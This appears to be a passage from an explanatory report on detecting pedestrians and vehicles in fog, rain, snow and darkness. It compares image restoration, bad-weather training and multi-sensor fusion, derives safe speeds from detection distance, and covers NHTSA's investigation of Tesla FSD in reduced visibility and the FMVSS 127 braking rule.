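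Nguyen and Le tested the detector on RTTS and on a harder mixture of images with severe fog, rain and snow. Their headline averages for RTTS are too high to be consistent with their scores at individual IoU thresholds, so the table uses average precision at an IoU of 0.5. The speeds are for an A100 GPU.

| System | Real haze (%) | Severe mixed weather (%) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, apparently trained on clear images | 46.2 | 9.3 | 54 |
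| ConvIR, then that detector | 46.4 | – | 17 |
| Histoformer, then that detector | 46.2 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| MoceIR, then that detector | 43.4 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| RT-DETR trained on bad weather | 47.0 | 19.3 | 54 |
| DENet enhancer, trained with the detector | 47.0 | 19.5 | 45 |
| FR-DETR | 48.4 | 23.4 | 32 |

Training the detector on bad weather doubled its score on the severe mixture without slowing it, while the best restoration network added 1.4 points. Nguyen and Le's own modules added another 4.1 points. All scores on this mixture are low, so even the best of these detectors would miss many objects.

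Fang and colleagues built C2FXNet, which classifies a scene as foggy, dark or clear and then sends its features to a matching group of layers. It also uses short text descriptions of each image, written by a separate vision-language model. C2FXNet scored 63.7% on RTTS and 71.1% on ExDark, compared with 62.0% and 69.2% for YOLOv7-tiny, the plain detector it is built on. Seven of the eight versions with added modules that the researchers tried did worse than the plain detector on RTTS, so part of the 1.7-point gain there could be luck in choosing the best version.

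The plain detector's 62.0% is more striking than the modules' gain, because Zhao and colleagues' haze-trained YOLOv8 scored 49.3% on the same images. Fang and colleagues trained on 41,685 images with nearly 158,000 boxes for people, while Zhao and colleagues used 8,111 images with about 13,000. The detectors and training procedures also differ, so the data may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is three times the gain from adding ConvIR to a clear-trained detector, which suggests that collecting more varied training images is a better first step than adding a restoration network.

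Results from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. IA-YOLO scores 37.5% on RTTS in Fang and colleagues' table and 47.7% in Zhao and colleagues', where its filters work with a newer detector.

### Reasons to keep restoration

One reason to use restoration is that the developer may be unable to retrain the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with a YOLOX detector trained on clear images. The table gives mAP in per cent, with the range across the restoration methods they tried. The dark images are real photographs from ExDark.

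| Detector and input | Synthetic rain | Synthetic snow | Synthetic fog | Real darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, untouched images | 68.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 48.0 |
| Clear-trained, restored images | 74.3–74.6 | 76.3–77.1 | 59.0–77.8 | 54.1–55.3 |
| Trained on degraded images, untouched images | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 53.5 |

In snow and fog, the best restoration methods beat retraining by about 2 points. The dark channel prior did best in fog, where it again had an advantage because the fog was generated with the equation the method is based on. AOD-Net lowered the score by 8 points.

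Brightening images taken in real darkness raised the score by 6 to 7 points, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' result. The detector in the bottom row had apparently not been trained on dark images, so this comparison provides little evidence about retraining. The two papers also used different detectors and brightening networks. Zero-DCE, one of the networks that helped here, does not learn by reversing artificial darkening, which may explain part of the disagreement.

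Zhang and colleagues' own network, UniDet-D, combines restoration and detection under a joint loss. Trained on clear, rainy, foggy and snowy images, it scored 80.0% in clear weather, slightly above the detector trained only on clear images. It avoided the drop in clear-weather accuracy that bad-weather training usually causes, perhaps partly because it is a larger network with three encoders. On real dark images it scored 61.3%, and adding synthetic darkness to its training raised this to 65.6%.

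People may also need to see a restored image, for example on a driver's night-view display or when a remote operator helps a stranded vehicle. The detector can run on the original frame while the screen shows the restored one, so restoration neither delays braking nor hides a pedestrian from the detector. The operator should be able to see the original too, in case restoration has erased a pedestrian.

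## What vehicles do when cameras cannot see enough

Restoration and better training both depend on the light that reached the camera. When that light no longer shows a pedestrian in time to brake, the vehicle needs another kind of sensor. Otherwise it has to slow down, hand control to a driver or stop.

### What other sensors measure

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the car and the object are approaching each other. Fog hardly weakens the waves, but radar locates objects poorly from side to side. A radar that can only separate directions 2 degrees apart cannot tell apart two objects 50 metres away if they are less than 1.7 metres from each other, so a pedestrian and a parked van beside them can appear as one object. Speed may not separate them either, because a pedestrian crossing directly ahead has almost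 the same closing speed as the van.

Lidar times pulses of laser light, usually near-infrared, and locates objects much more precisely. But the light crosses the fog twice, so the strength of the echo from distance d is proportional to

exp(−2βd) / d².

If a lidar can detect a pedestrian's coat at up to 200 metres in clear air, and fog scatters its light as strongly as it scatters visible light, this formula gives a range of 85 metres when visibility is 300 metres and 31 metres when visibility is 50 metres. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's contrast in a camera image fell below 5% at about 25 metres in 50-metre fog, so lidar offers little extra range there. Fog also reflects some of the lidar's light back to the sensor, and these echoes can hide the pedestrian's echo.

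A gated camera combines a flash of near-infrared light with a very fast shutter. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres and back, and 400 nanoseconds for 60 metres. A shutter that opens only between those times after the flash records objects 30 to 60 metres away and leaves out the flash's glare from nearer fog. The fog still weakens the light on its way to those objects and back.

Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that people and vehicles emit, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. They need no lighting, and headlights don't dazzle them. They help in thin mist but may offer little advantage in thick fog, because many fog droplets are about as large as these wavelengths or larger. Ordinary glass blocks heat radiation, so the camera has to sit outside the windscreen, exposed to dirt and water.

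| Sensor | Fog | Rain | Snow | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Little effect | Heavy rain removes about a third of the echo from 100 m | Wet snow on its cover can block it | No effect |
| Lidar | Much shorter range, false echoes | Wet roads reflect pulses away from the car | False echoes from flakes | No effect |
| Gated camera | Less glare from nearby fog, but a weaker signal | Drops on its window blur the image | Flakes at the chosen distance remain visible | Supplies its own light |
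| Thermal camera | Useful mainly in thin fog | Wet clothes cool and lose contrast | Heavy snowfall hides distant people | No effect |

### Combining the measurements

A fusion network combines data from several sensors and has to learn which sensors to rely on. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues addressed this problem in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020). They drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera. Because dense fog is rare and hard to record, they trained their detector only on clear-weather data and tested it in fog and snow.

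Their network estimates how much each sensor is recording from the entropy of its data in small patches:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the patch's pixels with value i. A patch of perfectly uniform fog has an entropy of zero, and one divided equally among eight values has 3 bits. The network exchanges features between the sensors at several stages and uses the entropy to control how much each contributes. In fog and snow, the combined detector did better than detectors using only a camera or only lidar. Entropy is an imperfect guide, however, because noise and falling snow also make a patch more varied without making it more useful.

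More sensors do not always improve perception much. In *FogDrive*, adding radar to a camera and lidar helped very little, though a radar with a wider view might do better.

### Estimating visibility and choosing a speed

When a detector finds no pedestrians, the road may be empty or fog may be hiding one. The vehicle therefore needs a separate estimate of how far away it can detect objects.

Lane markings offer one way to get it. Fog shrinks the brightness difference between a marking and the asphalt by the transmission t = exp(−βd). If two similar markings at distances d₁ and d₂ differ from the asphalt by C₁ and C₂ levels, then

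β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

For example, if the difference is 60 levels at 10 metres and 20 levels at 30 metres, β is 0.055 per metre and visibility is about 55 metres. Snow can cover the markings, and the calculation does not work for glare. A car with a detailed map could instead record the distance at which its detector first finds each mapped sign.

If D is the distance at which the system reliably detects a pedestrian, τ the delay before full braking and a the deceleration, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

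v = a (√(τ² + 2D/a) − τ).

The table uses the earlier values for automatic braking, a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. The last column assumes that the system alerts a driver, who takes 2.5 seconds to brake fully.

| Detection distance | Automatic braking, dry (km/h) | Automatic braking, wet (km/h) | Driver alerted, wet (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
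| 25 m | 56 | 44 | 26 |
| 50 m | 83 | 65 | 44 |
| 100 m | 123 | 95 | 72 |

In this formula, D should be the distance at which the car can detect a pedestrian, not the official visibility. If the official visibility in fog is 50 metres but the pedestrian is detectable only at 25 metres, a car that brakes automatically on a wet road should not exceed 44 km/h. Using D = 50 would allow 65 km/h, and a car at that speed would hit the pedestrian at about 51 km/h. Even 44 km/h is too fast to stop in time if someone steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead.

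### Alerting the driver or stopping

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to work. A driver-assistance system that leaves this domain can alert the driver, but the alert has to come early because a car at 80 km/h travels 56 metres in the 2.5 seconds before the driver begins full braking.

A robotaxi has no driver to alert. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If a Cybercab's cameras can no longer see enough, the vehicle has to slow down or find somewhere to stop.

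Waymo, which operates robotaxis with cameras, lidar and radar, said in 2021 that its cars measure fog as they drive through San Francisco so that the company can map where it is thick. In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a San Francisco street and blocked traffic. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog also risks a collision from behind, so a robotaxi ideally avoids the fog or pulls off the road before its sensors lose too much range.

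### The investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. It relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how it behaves when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images.

NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, it now covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person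 died and another was injured.

NHTSA now alleges more specifically that FSD's degradation detection system fails to detect when the cameras are performing poorly and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not alert the driver to the cameras' poor performance until immediately before impact, if at all. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

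Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility and alert the driver (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). These numbers are needed to calculate a safe speed. NHTSA also asked what testing supported a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, since a silent yellow alert is easier to miss.

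Drivers may also expect too much from the system. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain public statements that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions". In 2025, Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, had already asked Tesla how it reconciled statements that the system needs less driver attention with manuals that tell drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

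A new display could make this worse. FSD V15, which reached early-access users in November 2026, generates a moving picture of the surrounding street. Owners found that it can show a foggy road without the fog, according to 快科技's *超越人眼！特斯拉FSD V15能“看穿”浓雾* (2026). The picture may help explain what the car is about to do, but it could also reassure a driver who should be preparing to take over.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including the details of each crash, to September 23. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. As of early December, no public report showed that NHTSA had done either.

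### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla started removing radar in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that conflicting readings from different sensors create ambiguity, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written summary of the dispute, reports that Tesla later developed a more precise radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it too on the grounds that it made the combined signal noisier.

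The conflict Musk describes is real. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a radar misses 20%, independently of each other. Suppose also that the camera causes one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres and the radar causes five, for instance when it detects metal signs and bridges.

| When the car brakes | Pedestrians missed | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects something | 10% | 1 |
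| Either sensor detects something | 2% | About 6 |
| Both sensors detect something | 28% | Close to 0 |

A car that brakes whenever either its camera or its radar detects something stops for no reason six times as often as it would with the camera alone, and drivers behind may run into it. Braking only when both detect something avoids the false alarms but nearly triples the misses. Adding a radar can therefore make a car less safe if its software combines the measurements badly.

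Cameras alone can also work well at night. In the IIHS trials described earlier, the Subaru Forester, which had no radar, hit the dummy far less often than the two cars with radar. Tesla can also collect a great deal of varied training video because millions of its cars share a single design, and varied training data seemed to help detectors more than image restoration did.

Tesla says it keeps improving the cameras' performance. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the name means that FSD reads raw sensor data, the update could help in dark areas but not where glare has saturated the pixels. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had the update. Tesla also says V15 chooses better speeds in bad weather and is 25 times better in critical safety situations. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive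 Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not given the baseline for the "25 times" figure.

Different kinds of sensors fail for different reasons, which is the argument for combining them. Low sun can blind every forward camera at once, however many a car has, but it does not affect radar. In the crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, a radar might have measured its distance through the glare. Cost is also less of an objection than it used to be. 试驾备忘录 puts lidar at roughly a thousand yuan, cheap enough for cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan.

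Fusion software can give radar more weight when the camera image is washed out and less when the view is clear, instead of following either of the fixed rules in the table. Bijelic and colleagues' network did this using entropy. A second sensor can also reveal a problem with the first. If radar keeps tracking a car ahead that the camera has lost, the disagreement is a reason to slow down and alert the driver, even if the system cannot determine which sensor is right.

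This strengthens the case for using several sensors in fog and glare, provided the software combines them well. The investigation has not shown that removing radar caused the nine crashes. NHTSA is examining an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but has not published its contents. The agency also requested Tesla's tests in reduced visibility from before and after the company removed radar. Comparing similar cars with and without radar would provide much better evidence than comparing Tesla with other manufacturers.

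### Legal requirements at night

No US rule yet requires a new car to brake for pedestrians in the dark, because carmakers do not have to comply yet with FMVSS 127, the 2024 standard described earlier. NHTSA has proposed a further delay that would give small manufacturers until September 2032, but the proposal is not final.

Under the standard, a car must brake automatically for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h) (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Stopping from that speed takes 39 metres with a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, so the car would have to detect the pedestrian at least that far away. The car must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, which cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

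Carmakers and safety groups disagree about the timetable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. NHTSA defends the extension by saying the technology has progressed less than expected. It is inviting evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake for no reason. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and especially hard to understand while the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

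The standard would not determine how a car should behave in bad weather, because its test procedure excludes rain, snow and fog. A car could pass every night test without showing that it can detect a pedestrian in those conditions.
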